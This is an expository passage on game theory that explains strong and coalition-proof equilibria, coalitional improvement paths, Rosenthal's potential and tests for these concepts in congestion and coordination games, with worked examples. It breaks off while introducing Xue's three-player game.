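# Strong Equilibrium and Coalitional Improvement Paths in Strategic Games

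## Games, group moves and the questions to settle

A strong equilibrium is an outcome of a game from which no group of players can change its choices so that every member of the group gains. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result also depends on what others do. The better-known Nash equilibrium rules out only gains by one player acting alone. That is a reasonable test of stability when people decide separately, but a weak one when they can talk first, because two firms or a street of commuters may find a change that benefits all of them and that none would make alone.

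Many games that have a Nash equilibrium have no strong equilibrium, so much of the theory is about whether play settles down when groups of players, one after another, change their strategies to make their members better off. A sequence of such moves is called a coalitional improvement path. If the path ends, it ends at a strong equilibrium, because it continues as long as some group can gain by moving.

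### The basic terms

A strategic game consists of players, numbered 1 to *n*, and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. All players choose their strategies at once. A joint strategy, also called an outcome or strategy profile, contains one strategy for each player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every joint strategy. Strategies here are pure, meaning that players do not randomise. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but there may be none in pure strategies. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the losing player always wants to turn their own coin over.

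A coalition is any non-empty set of players, including a single player or the set of all players. A deviation by a coalition *K* from a joint strategy *s* is another joint strategy that differs from *s* only in the choices of members of *K*. The deviation is profitable when every member of *K* gets strictly more than before, even if players outside *K* lose heavily. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Games on Graphs*, require every member of the coalition to change strategy, and point out that this makes no difference to which outcomes are equilibria. If a player gains while keeping the old strategy, that player can be removed from the coalition, and the others still gain by the same move.

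The equilibrium concepts differ only in which coalitions must have no profitable deviation. At a Nash equilibrium, no single player has one. At a *k*-equilibrium, no coalition of at most *k* players has one, and at a strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size does. Every strong equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the converse often fails.

An improvement path starts from any joint strategy, and one player at a time makes a profitable deviation for as long as somebody has one. If the path ends, it ends at a Nash equilibrium. In the coalitional version, called a c-improvement path, coalitions can make profitable deviations too. Players on either kind of path are short-sighted and compare only the present outcome with the next one, ignoring how others will respond.

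Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues state their games in payoffs, which players want to raise, while writers on traffic and networks mostly use costs, which players want to lower. A cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the two forms are equivalent, but every inequality changes direction. Each game below is labelled "payoff" or "cost".

### Two drivers and two roads

Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, give about the smallest example in which single moves and group moves lead to different outcomes. Two drivers each choose one of two roads between the same origin and destination. Road *a* costs a driver 0 when used alone and 2 when shared. Road *b* costs a driver 3 when used alone and 1 when shared. The last column of the table gives Rosenthal's potential, defined below.

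| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Cost to driver 1 | Cost to driver 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *a* | *b* | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *b* | *a* | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *b* | *b* | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If driver 2 is on *a*, driver 1's cost is 2 on road *a* and 3 on road *b*. If driver 2 is on *b*, driver 1's cost is 0 on *a* and 1 on *b*. Either way, driver 1's cost is lower by 1 on *a*, and the same holds for driver 2. Any driver on *b* therefore has a profitable deviation, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose *a*. Each driver's cost is then 2, but it would be 1 if both moved to *b*.

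The game's only Nash equilibrium is not strong, so it has no strong equilibrium. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose roads instead of choosing whether to confess.

Suppose both drivers start on *b*. Driver 1 switches to *a*, which lowers her cost from 1 to 0 and leaves driver 2 alone on *b* with a cost of 3. Driver 2 then follows and lowers his cost to 2. If drivers can only move one at a time, the path ends after these two steps. If they can also move together, they both return to *b*, and the loop can repeat forever, even though every step benefits everyone who takes it.

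### Rosenthal's potential and the effects it omits

The two-road game is a congestion game, in which each player chooses a set of resources from a list of allowed sets, and the total number of resources is finite. The cost of a resource to each of its users depends only on how many users it has, and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources in the chosen set. On a road network, the resources are stretches of road and a player's allowed sets are the routes from that player's origin to their destination. Costs that rise with use can represent travel times, while costs that fall with use can represent each user's share of the cost of building a cable or pipe. In the two-road game, costs rise with use on road *a* and fall with use on road *b*, and Holzman and Monderer conclude that guaranteeing a strong equilibrium requires assuming the same direction for all resources.

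Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof needs a single function on joint strategies. Write $c_r(k)$ for the cost of resource $r$ to each user when it has $k$ users, and $n_r(s)$ for the number of users it has at the joint strategy $s$. Then

$$P(s) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(s)} c_r(k).$$

For each resource, the sum is the cost to a lone user, plus the cost to each user when there are two, and so on up to the current number of users.

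When one player drops some resources and takes up others, only the terms of $P$ for those resources change. If a dropped resource had $n$ users, the sum loses $c_r(n)$, which was the player's cost for that resource. If a newly chosen resource had $m$ users, the sum gains $c_r(m+1)$, which is the player's cost for the new resource. The change in $P$ therefore equals the change in the player's own cost, which makes $P$ an exact potential. In a finite game $P$ has a minimum, and any joint strategy that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could lower their cost by moving alone would also lower $P$. Single-player improvement paths always end, because $P$ falls at each step, so no joint strategy can repeat, and there are only finitely many of them.

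In the two-road game, the potential is 0 + 2 = 2 when both drivers are on *a*, 0 + 3 = 3 when they split, and 3 + 1 = 4 when both are on *b*. If the drivers switch from *b* to *a* one at a time, the potential falls from 4 to 3 to 2, each time by the 1 that the mover saves. If they then move back to *b* together, each driver's cost drops from 2 to 1, but the potential rises from 2 to 4.

To see why, we can split the joint move into two steps. Driver 1 moves first, which raises his cost from 2 to 3 and the potential by 1. Driver 2 then moves, which raises his cost from 0 to 1 and the potential by 1 again. Each driver loses 1 by his own step but gains 2 from the other's, so both end up better off by 1. When driver 1 leaves *a*, driver 2's cost there falls from 2 to 0, and when driver 2 arrives on *b*, driver 1's cost there falls from 3 to 1. Changes in Rosenthal's potential reflect only a move's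 effect on the mover. That is enough when players act alone, but group moves often benefit the members precisely because of their effects on each other.

No function can fall at every profitable deviation by a coalition in this game, because it would have to fall three times around the loop and still end at its starting value.

Rosenthal's function does sometimes track group moves, though. Holzman and Monderer also consider two drivers choosing between two roads that each cost less when shared. Road *a* costs 2 to a lone user and 0 to each of two, while road *b* costs 2 to a lone user and 1 to each of two. The drivers are in a Nash equilibrium when both use *a* or both use *b*, but only the equilibrium on *a* is strong. The potential is 2 with both on *a*, 3 with both on *b* and 4 when they split. When the pair moves together from *b* to *a*, each driver's cost falls from 1 to 0 and the potential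 falls from 3 to 2. Whether an exact potential tracks group moves as well as individual ones has to be proved for each class of games.

### Coordination games on graphs

The other running example uses payoffs. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues define a coordination game on an undirected graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs. Each node is a player that picks a colour from its own list, and its payoff is the number of neighbours that picked the same colour. In one of their illustrations, customers choose among mobile phone providers. A customer gains from sharing a provider with friends and relatives, cares little about strangers' choices, and may not have access to every provider.

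An exact potential is easy to find here: count the edges whose two ends have the same colour. When a node changes colour, only the edges at that node can change status. Before the move, the number of same-coloured edges at the node was its old payoff; afterwards, it is its new payoff. So the count changes by exactly the mover's gain. As payoffs are whole numbers, every profitable single move raises the count by at least 1, and an improvement path can have no more steps than the graph has edges. (The sum of all players' payoffs is twice the count, because each same-coloured edge pays one unit at both ends.)

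Group moves upset this count too, as a construction by Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues shows. The numbers stay small with four central players, who are all neighbours of one another. Each central player also has two outer neighbours, who can choose only a colour private to the three of them. A central player can choose either that private colour or a common colour *x*.

When all four central players start on their private colours, each earns 2 and the graph has 8 same-coloured edges. A central player who switches to *x* alone earns 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If all four switch to *x* together, each earns 3, but the number of same-coloured edges falls to 6. Each edge between two movers adds one unit to both their payoffs but only one edge to the count, while each abandoned edge to an outer neighbour removes one unit from the central player's payoff and one edge from the count. The movers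 therefore gain 12 units and lose 8, while the count gains 6 edges and loses 8. The eight outer players lose one unit each.

The private colours give the highest count of any joint strategy in this game. Maximising the potential, the standard way to find a Nash equilibrium, therefore leads to an outcome that four players would abandon together. The game still has a strong equilibrium, in which all four choose *x*. No group can improve on it because each central player earns 3, the most any of them can earn in any joint strategy, and the outer players have no choice to make.

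### Where the ideas come from

Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959 and restated it in nearly its current form in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed coalition-proofness for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. A coalition-proof agreement has to withstand only those group deviations that would themselves hold, whereas strong equilibrium, as Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain, also guards against deviations that would fall apart. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied how people with little information settle on a convention. Weak acyclicity, the property that at least one improvement path from every starting point ends, comes from that work, although Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials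 and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, notes that Young's version let players move only to best replies. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general theory of potentials and singled out the games in which every improvement path is finite. Holzman and Law-Yone began the study of strong equilibrium in congestion games with rising costs in 1997.

Aumann had repeated play in mind, and this changes the conclusion about the two drivers. His "supergame" consists of infinitely many rounds of one game, and a player's payoff in it is the long-run average. By his 1959 theorem, the payoffs at strong equilibria of the supergame are the same as the payoffs at the "acceptable" points of the single game, where for every coalition the remaining players can prevent its members from all doing better. Both drivers on *b* is acceptable. If one driver tries to get a cost below 1,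 the other can take *a* and hold that driver's cost to at least 2. The two drivers cannot both get below 1, because their costs always add up to at least 2. In the supergame, each driver can therefore stay on *b* until the other leaves it, and then take *a* in every later round. If both do this, neither driver alone nor the pair can do better in the long run. In a game played only once, there are no later rounds in which to carry out this threat.

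### Four questions in working order

Someone studying a particular game usually asks whether a given outcome is stable. The answer depends on who may move. When both drivers use *a*, neither can gain by switching alone, but both can gain by switching to *b* together. One may also ask whether their agreement to use *b* would last, since each driver would then want to switch back to *a*.

The next question is whether group moves must end, whatever the starting point and whichever coalition moves at each step. If they must, the game has a strong equilibrium, and short-sighted groups will reach one. If some paths run in circles, the question becomes whether group moves can end, that is, whether at least one sequence of them leads from every starting point to a strong equilibrium. If the game has no strong equilibrium, as with the two drivers, group moves can never end, and the remaining task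 is to find the strongest guarantee the game allows, such as an outcome that resists all coalitions up to a certain size.

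## Checking whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium

Aumann's definition comes down to a single condition. Write $p_i(s)$ for player $i$'s payoff at the joint strategy $s$, and $(s'_K, s_{-K})$ for the joint strategy in which the members of $K$ switch to $s'_K$ and everyone else stays put. Then $s$ is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition $K$ and no $s'_K$ with

$$p_i(s'_K, s_{-K}) > p_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \in K.$$

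To test directly whether an outcome $s$ is a strong equilibrium, the tester checks whether any of the $2^n - 1$ coalitions in a game with $n$ players has a joint move that benefits every member. If any coalition has such a move, $s$ is not a strong equilibrium. If none does, it is. Each other joint strategy corresponds to exactly one coalition, the players whose choices differ from $s$, so the tester can instead go through all the other joint strategies and check whether all of those players gain. With 20 players and three strategies each, there are 1,048,575 coalitions and almost 3.5 billion joint strategies.

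Two necessary conditions are worth checking first. A strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, which means that no one-player coalition has a profitable deviation. It must also be weakly Pareto efficient, which means that no other outcome gives every player more. If another outcome did, the players who choose differently in it would form a coalition with a profitable deviation.

These two conditions are sufficient in a two-player game, where the only coalitions are the single players and the pair, but they are not sufficient in larger games. In the earlier game with four central players and eight outer ones, the private colours meet both conditions because the outer players already earn their maximum of 1, but the four central players gain by switching to *x* together.

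### Four players on a ring

*Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) gives an example small enough to check in full. Players 1, 2, 3 and 4 play a coordination game on a ring, each with two neighbours and a choice of colour *a* or *b*. At (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*) every player matches one neighbour and earns 1.

With two colours, each coalition has only one joint move in which all its members change, so the 15 coalitions give 15 moves to check.

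| Players who switch | Coalitions | Movers' payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 each |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 each |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 each |
| Three players | 4 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| All four | 1 | 1 each |

No player gains by deviating alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It is not strong, because players 3 and 4 can both raise their payoffs from 1 to 2 by switching to *a* together, and players 1 and 2 can do the same by switching to *b*. If we check the four single players first and then the pair 1 and 2, we can stop at the fifth coalition.

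Checking the outcome (*a*, *a*, *a*, *a*) requires no search. Each player matches both neighbours and earns 2, the highest payoff in the game, so no coalition has a profitable deviation.

### Choices the tester has to make

The definition counts a coalition's move only if every member gains. A tester could also count moves in which at least one member gains and none loses. Outcomes that pass this test are called strictly strong or super strong equilibria. Every such outcome is also a strong equilibrium, as Shinohara (2004) notes in *Coalition-proofness and Dominance Relations*, because a move that benefits every member also meets the looser condition.

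In their paper on undirected graphs, Apt and colleagues give an example with three players in a line. The left player can choose only *a*, the right only *b*, and the middle either. The middle player earns 1 with either colour, and the end player whose colour differs from the middle player's earns 0. Under the strict test both outcomes are strong equilibria, because the only player who can move never gains. Under the weak test neither is. If the middle player is on *a*, the middle and right players can form a coalition in which the middle one switches to *b* and still earns 1, while the right one goes from 0 to 1. The left and middle players can then form a coalition to reverse the switch.

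The player who gains in this example does not change strategy, so a weak test that checks only coalitions in which every member changes strategy would miss this deviation.

In *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) say that most kinds of game are not guaranteed to have a super strong equilibrium, and give an example with three players and two identical resources whose cost rises with use. Either two players share a resource or all three do. If all three share, any one of them gains by leaving. If two share, one of them can move to the other resource, where her cost stays the same because she again has one companion, and the player she leaves behind gains because he is now alone. The strict test accepts every two-one split, because the two who share cannot both end up alone. Which test is appropriate depends on whether people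 would move merely to help someone else, which is more plausible within a family or a firm than among strangers.

The tester can also check only coalitions of at most *k* players, which tests for a *k*-equilibrium instead of a strong equilibrium. This is reasonable when large groups would find it hard to organise, but an outcome that passes may fail once coalitions of *k* + 1 players are allowed. Apt and colleagues describe an eight-player coordination game in which four players choose colour *a* and four choose *b*. None of the 162 coalitions of up to four players has a profitable deviation, but a coalition of five does. If its members all switch to a third colour, the payoffs of two of them rise from 3 to 4 and those of the other three rise from 1 to 2.

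Instead of limiting the size of coalitions, one can specify which coalitions can act. Caskurlu and colleagues divide the players into fixed groups. They prove that when players choose among identical resources whose cost rises with use, there is an outcome where no single player, no group, and not even all players together can change strategies in a way that benefits at least one of them and harms none.

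Whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium can depend on whether players may randomise. In a game of Aumann's, player 1 can end play, with payoffs of 2 to herself and 1 to player 2, or pass the choice to player 2, who picks between payoffs (6, 0) and (0, 6). Suppose player 1 ends play and player 2's strategy is to pick (0, 6) if given the choice. This is a strong equilibrium in pure strategies, because player 1 would get 0 by passing alone, player 2 cannot change the outcome alone, and a joint move to (6, 0) would hurt player 2. If mixed strategies are allowed, it is no longer a strong equilibrium, because player 1 can pass and player 2 can toss a coin to choose, which raises both players' expected payoffs to 3.

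Players can also create stability by randomising together. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider a three-player version of matching pennies. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each from player 3, and otherwise they each pay player 3 a penny. When all three toss independently, players 1 and 2 expect to lose half a penny each, and they can raise this to zero by both showing heads. The pair can also gain by deviating together from any of the pure equilibria, so the game has no strong equilibrium in pure or independently mixed strategies. But if players 1 and 2 follow one shared coin toss while player 3 tosses separately, everyone expects zero and no coalition can do better. The rest of the discussion considers only pure strategies and strict gains.

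### Shorter tests for coordination games

The structure of a game can make most coalitions irrelevant. Apt and colleagues (2019) study coordination games on directed graphs, where an edge from *j* to *i* rewards *i*, but not *j*, when both choose the same colour. Edges may have different weights, and a player may receive a bonus for certain colours.

Suppose a coalition has a profitable deviation from a Nash equilibrium, and take any member *i*. If none of the players with an edge to *i* switched to *i*'s new colour in the same move, then *i* would also have profited by switching alone, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. So at least one coalition member with an edge to *i* switches to the same colour. The same argument applies to that member, so we can keep following edges backwards. Because the coalition is finite, this trail eventually returns to a player it has already passed,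 and the players between the two visits form a directed cycle whose members all switch to one colour.

Apt and colleagues state a stronger version of the result in their Lemma 17, that every member of the coalition lies on such a cycle. Their argument does not establish this, and a small example shows that the claim can be false. In a game from *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016), players 1 and 2 have edges to each other, are on *a* and *b*, earn nothing, and can both gain by switching to *c*. If we add a third player who is on *d*, can also choose *c*, and has one incoming edge from player 2 and no outgoing edge, then all three gain by switching to *c*, but the third player is on no cycle.

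The weaker statement is enough for testing. On a graph without directed cycles, every Nash equilibrium is strong, so it is enough to check single players. If the whole graph is one directed cycle, only the coalition of all players can profitably deviate from a Nash equilibrium, and all of them must switch to the same colour. The tester therefore checks each player alone, then one joint switch for each colour that every player can choose. The result is less useful on an undirected graph, because each edge works in both directions and so forms a cycle of two players, like players 3 and 4 on the ring.

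For graphs with many cycles, Algorithm 2 of Apt and colleagues finds the largest coalition that can profitably switch to a given colour *c*. It starts with all players who can choose *c* but have not, and calculates what each would earn if they all switched. If a player would not gain, the algorithm drops that player and recalculates, until everyone left would gain or nobody is left.

Five players are joined by the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Each also has one outer neighbour, who can choose only a colour private to the two of them. The five start on their private colours, earn 1 each, and can switch to a common colour *x*.

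| Candidates | Payoffs if all candidates switch to *x* | Player dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | none |

Player 5 would only match player 4 and so would still earn 1. Player 4 would gain only if player 5 joined. Players 1, 2 and 3 would each earn 2 instead of 1, so the starting outcome is not a strong equilibrium. The tester needed three rounds instead of checking all 31 coalitions of these five players.

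The procedure works because a player's payoff never falls when more players choose the same strategy, a property called positive population monotonicity. A player who would not gain if all the candidates switched would not gain if fewer of them did. So the tester never drops anyone who belongs to a coalition whose members would all gain by switching.

In a coordination game, the procedure needs to run only once for each colour. Apt and colleagues show in their paper on undirected graphs that if a coalition gains by moving to several colours, the members who move to any one of those colours also gain without the rest. This is because they still match each other and any outsiders already on that colour. The number of steps therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the game, even though the number of coalitions grows exponentially.

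### Why a size limit can make testing harder

Limiting the size of coalitions can make the test harder. Apt and colleagues prove that deciding whether an outcome is a *k*-equilibrium is co-NP-complete when *k* is part of the input. A coalition of at most *k* players that can profitably deviate is enough to show that an outcome fails, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

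The proof turns the problem of finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all neighbours of one another, into the problem of checking an outcome. It takes any graph and a number *k*, and lets each node choose between a private colour and a common colour *y*. It also gives each node *k* − 2 outer neighbours who can choose only that node's private colour. When all the original nodes choose their private colours, each earns *k* − 2. If the members of a clique of *k* nodes all switch to *y*, each earns *k* − 1. Conversely, if a coalition of at most *k* nodes gains by switching, each member must have at least *k* − 1 neighbours in the coalition, so the coalition is a clique of *k* nodes. The private colours therefore form a *k*-equilibrium exactly when the graph has no clique of size *k*, and deciding whether a graph has such a clique is a standard hard problem.

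Algorithm 2 does not help here because it finds the largest successful coalition, while checking against a size limit requires the smallest. If it returns 30 players and the limit is 10, this does not show whether 10 of them could gain without the other 20.

Checking becomes difficult when *k*, the limit on coalition size, grows with the game. With a small fixed limit, checking every coalition remains practical. For example, 100 players form 166,750 coalitions of at most three. For larger limits, the check needs a graph with a helpful structure, such as a colour forest, where for each colour, the players who can choose it form a graph without cycles. Apt and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. It works through each tree from the leaves to the root and records, for each node, the size of the smallest coalition below it that would gain.

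Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, with player 2 as the root. Their current payoffs are 0, 1 and 0, and all three can switch to *x*. Players 1 and 3 each gain by switching if player 2 also switches. Player 2 gains only if both of them switch, because one match on *x* would just equal the current payoff of 1. The smallest coalition whose members all gain therefore has three players, so the outcome is a 2-equilibrium but not a 3-equilibrium.

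### Deviations that would not last

An outcome that passes the full test is very stable, since no group can improve on it, even briefly. Failure is harder to interpret. Moreno and Wooders consider the concept too strong and illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-road game. Mutual defection fails the test because both players gain by moving to cooperation. But either player would then gain again by defecting, so Moreno and Wooders argue that the move to cooperation should not count against an agreement to defect.

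The objection depends on whether groups can make binding agreements. If the two players could sign an enforceable contract to cooperate, their joint move would last, so the strong test would correctly reject mutual defection. Without contracts, a tester who finds a profitable deviation must also check whether the deviating players would stick to it. On the ring they would, because everyone earns the maximum after players 3 and 4 switch to *a*. Bernheim and colleagues made this check part of the definition of a coalition-proof equilibrium.

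## Checking whether an outcome is coalition-proof

A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand profitable deviations that would last. Whether a deviation by five players would last depends on what any smaller group of them could do next, so the definition starts with single players and works up to larger groups.

At each stage, the players outside a coalition *K* keep their choices from an outcome *s*, and the members of *K* play a smaller game among themselves, called the reduced game on *K*.

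### The definition and a procedure

Bernheim and colleagues define coalition-proofness by the number of players:

- In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy pays that player more.
- In a game with *n* players, an outcome is self-enforcing if, for every coalition *K* with fewer than *n* members, the choices of *K* are coalition-proof in the reduced game on *K*.
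- A self-enforcing outcome is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing outcome pays every player more.

This is not circular, because a reduced game on such a *K* has fewer than *n* players, and the definition already covers games of that size.

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are the single players, so the self-enforcing outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. A coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players. In the two-road game, the outcome where both drivers take *a* is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium. Every finite two-player game that has a Nash equilibrium also has a coalition-proof one, which the tester can find by starting from any Nash equilibrium and repeatedly moving to one that is better for both players until none exists.

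*Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) gives a short test for three players. An outcome is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium and, with the third player's strategy fixed, no pair can move to another Nash equilibrium of their reduced game that gives both higher payoffs. The tester then compares the self-enforcing outcomes.

Larger games are easier to check by working with deviations, as Moreno and Wooders do. A deviation by one player always lasts. A deviation by a larger coalition lasts if no smaller group of its members can then make a profitable deviation that itself lasts. An outcome is coalition-proof if no coalition has a profitable deviation that lasts. Moreno and Wooders prove that this definition gives the same equilibria as the 1987 one.

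The tester can therefore go through the coalitions in order of size. If a single player has a profitable deviation, the outcome fails. If a pair has one, the tester checks whether either member would then gain by moving alone, and the outcome fails if neither would. If three players have one, the tester checks their single moves and then the moves of each pair among them, and so on. Each profitable deviation by two or more players requires its own smaller test, so this takes more work than testing for a strong equilibrium.

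The strong-equilibrium test is therefore worth running first, because every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. At a strong equilibrium no coalition has a profitable deviation, so none has a lasting one. The recursive definition gives the same result by induction on the number of players. Suppose the claim holds for games with fewer than *n* players, and let *s* be a strong equilibrium of an *n*-player game. The choices of any smaller coalition are a strong equilibrium of its reduced game, because a deviation there is also a deviation in the whole game. By assumption those choices are coalition-proof, so *s* is self-enforcing. No outcome pays every player more than *s*, so no self-enforcing outcome does, and *s* is coalition-proof.

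### Three players and a worse equilibrium

The standard example, usually credited to Bernheim and colleagues, has three players with two strategies each. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses C1 | Player 3 chooses C2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| A2 and B2 | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
| A1 and B2, or A2 and B1 | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |

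Players 1 and 2 always want to match, because a mismatch gives them −5 and the worst match gives them −2. Player 3 does better with C1 if the others play A1 and B1 (10 rather than 0), and with C2 if they play A2 and B2 (5 rather than −5). So there are two Nash equilibria, (A1, B1, C1) with payoffs 0, 0, 10 and (A2, B2, C2) with payoffs −1, −1, 5.

At (A1, B1, C1), players 1 and 2 can move together to A2 and B2, which raises both their payoffs from 0 to 1. Neither would then gain by moving back alone, since that would produce a mismatch. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so (A1, B1, C1) is not coalition-proof.

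At (A2, B2, C2), players 1 and 2 would get −2 each by moving to A1 and B1. Players 1 and 3 cannot both gain, because with player 2 on B2, player 1 gets more than −1 only if player 3 switches to C1 and drops to −5. The same holds for players 2 and 3. All three do gain by moving to (A1, B1, C1), but players 1 and 2 would then switch back to A2 and B2, so this deviation does not last. No other outcome makes all three better off.

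The only coalition-proof equilibrium is therefore (A2, B2, C2), which is worse for every player than the other Nash equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is strong, and group moves can cycle between the two.

This result makes sense because players 1 and 2 each get exactly 1 more by playing A2 and B2 together than by playing A1 and B1, whatever player 3 chooses. Player 3 can work this out, and so has good reason not to rely on a promise from them to play A1 and B1.

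### Strict and weak gain

Every outcome that is strong under the weak test of gain is also strong under the strict one. With three players, however, an outcome can be coalition-proof under the weak test but not under the strict one. Changing player 2's payoff at (A2, B2, C1) in the table from 1 to 0 gives an example. Up to relabelling, it is the one by Hideo Konishi, Michel Le Breton and Shlomo Weber that Shinohara reproduces.

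If every member of a deviating coalition must gain, players 1 and 2 no longer have a profitable deviation from (A1, B1, C1), because player 2 would get 0 either way. That outcome is now a strong equilibrium. It also gives every player more than (A2, B2, C2), so it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. If it is enough that one member gains and none loses, player 2 will join player 1 in deviating, so (A1, B1, C1) is not coalition-proof, as before. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is then (A2, B2, C2).

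The reason is that a looser standard of gain makes it easier to upset an outcome, but also easier to upset the deviations from that outcome. In this example, (A2, B2, C2) survives under weak gain only because a further move, from which player 2 gains nothing, would undo the move to (A1, B1, C1). Anyone who reports a coalition-proof equilibrium should therefore state which kind of gain they mean.

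Shinohara gives three conditions under which every coalition-proof equilibrium under weak gain is also one under strict gain. First, strategies are numbers, and a player's payoff depends only on their own number and the sum of the others'. Second, a rise in that sum either always helps players or always hurts them. Third, the larger the sum, the less a player gains by choosing a higher number, a property called strategic substitutes. The usual example is firms choosing how much to produce for the same market, where one firm's extra output makes extra output less profitable for its rivals.

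In another of Shinohara's examples, players decide whether to join a scheme that produces a public good. Those who join share the cost, while the others enjoy the good for free. Suppose there are three players, and payoffs are scaled so that for every participant in the scheme, each participant gets 1 and each outsider gets 2. The Nash equilibria are the outcomes with one or two participants. If an outsider joins a lone participant, she still gets 2, but the participant's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Under weak gain, these two players can therefore upset the one-participant outcome, and only the outcomes with two participants are coalition-proof. Under strict gain, all the Nash equilibria are coalition-proof.

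That last result holds for this whole class of games, and a step from Shinohara's proof helps to show why. Suppose that each player gains when the others' sum rises, and that one Nash equilibrium *y* gives everybody a higher payoff than another, *x*. Each player was already choosing a best reply at *x*, so they can do better at *y* only if the others' sum is higher there. But with strategic substitutes, a player who faces a higher sum has no reason to choose a higher number. So nobody's number is higher at *y*, and the sums cannot be higher either, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed covers games in which players lose when the others' sum rises.

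So in these games and all their reduced games, no Nash equilibrium is better for every player than another. Checking coalitions from pairs upward then shows that every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof under strict gain. The result extends to games where each player responds to a different group of others, such as neighbours on a network. In such games the strict test rules out no Nash equilibria, but the weak test still can.

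### When strong and coalition-proof coincide

Le Breton, Konishi and Weber (1996), in *Equivalence of strong and coalition-proof Nash equilibria in games without spillovers*, looked for games in which the possibility of further deviations makes no difference. They studied games without spillovers, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on who else has chosen it. They found that the important property is population monotonicity, meaning that the payoff moves in one direction as the group on the same strategy grows. The quick test for coordination games relies on the positive version, in which the payoff never falls.

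Suppose that an outcome *s* of a game with positive population monotonicity is not a strong equilibrium, so that some coalition has a profitable deviation. As in coordination games, the members who move to any one strategy would still gain if the other members stayed put, because staying put cannot take anyone away from that strategy. So some coalition can profitably switch to one common strategy. Let *K* be the smallest such coalition, and *c* the strategy it switches to.

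Suppose that, after this switch, a smaller part of *K* could gain by moving again. By the same reasoning, that part contains a group *L* whose members all gain by moving to one common strategy *d*. If *L* instead moved straight from *s* to *d*, everyone who is on *d* after the two moves would also be on it, perhaps along with other members of *K* who would never have left *d*. The members of *L* would therefore get at least as much as they do after both moves, which is more than they got at *s*. Any of them who were already on *d* at *s* would stay there. They cannot all have been on *d*, because then they would already have had the higher payoff at *s*.

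So at least part of *L* could have profited by switching to *d* from the start. This is a contradiction, because *L* is smaller than *K*, and *K* was the smallest coalition that could profitably switch to one strategy. No part of *K* can therefore gain by moving again, so the deviation lasts and *s* is not coalition-proof. Hence every coalition-proof equilibrium in these games is strong, and the converse is true in all games.

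In the game with four central players and eight outer ones, for instance, the smallest coalition that can gain by leaving the private colours consists of all four central players, since three would earn only 2 each on *x*, the same as before. Once all four have moved, a player who went back to the private colour would drop from 3 to 2, so the move lasts. In the two-road game, by contrast, road *a* becomes more attractive when others leave it. Once both drivers have moved to *b*, road *a* is empty, and each of them wants to go back.

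Because of this equivalence, the quick procedure that finds the largest coalition able to switch to each colour in a coordination game also determines whether a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, without recursion.

An exact potential guarantees a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong or coalition-proof one. Every coordination game on an undirected graph has an exact potential, yet one such game with ten players has no strong equilibrium. By the equivalence, it has no coalition-proof equilibrium either. At every outcome of that game, some group of players would want to deviate, even if we count only groups whose members would stick to their new choices.

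### Games without a coalition-proof equilibrium

Existence can also fail in a much smaller game. In *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, Xue (1999) considers a game in which player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. The payoffs are (1, 2, 3) at (U, L, A), (2, 3, 1) at (D, R, A), and (3, 1, 2) at (U, R, B). Everyone gets 0 at all other outcomes.

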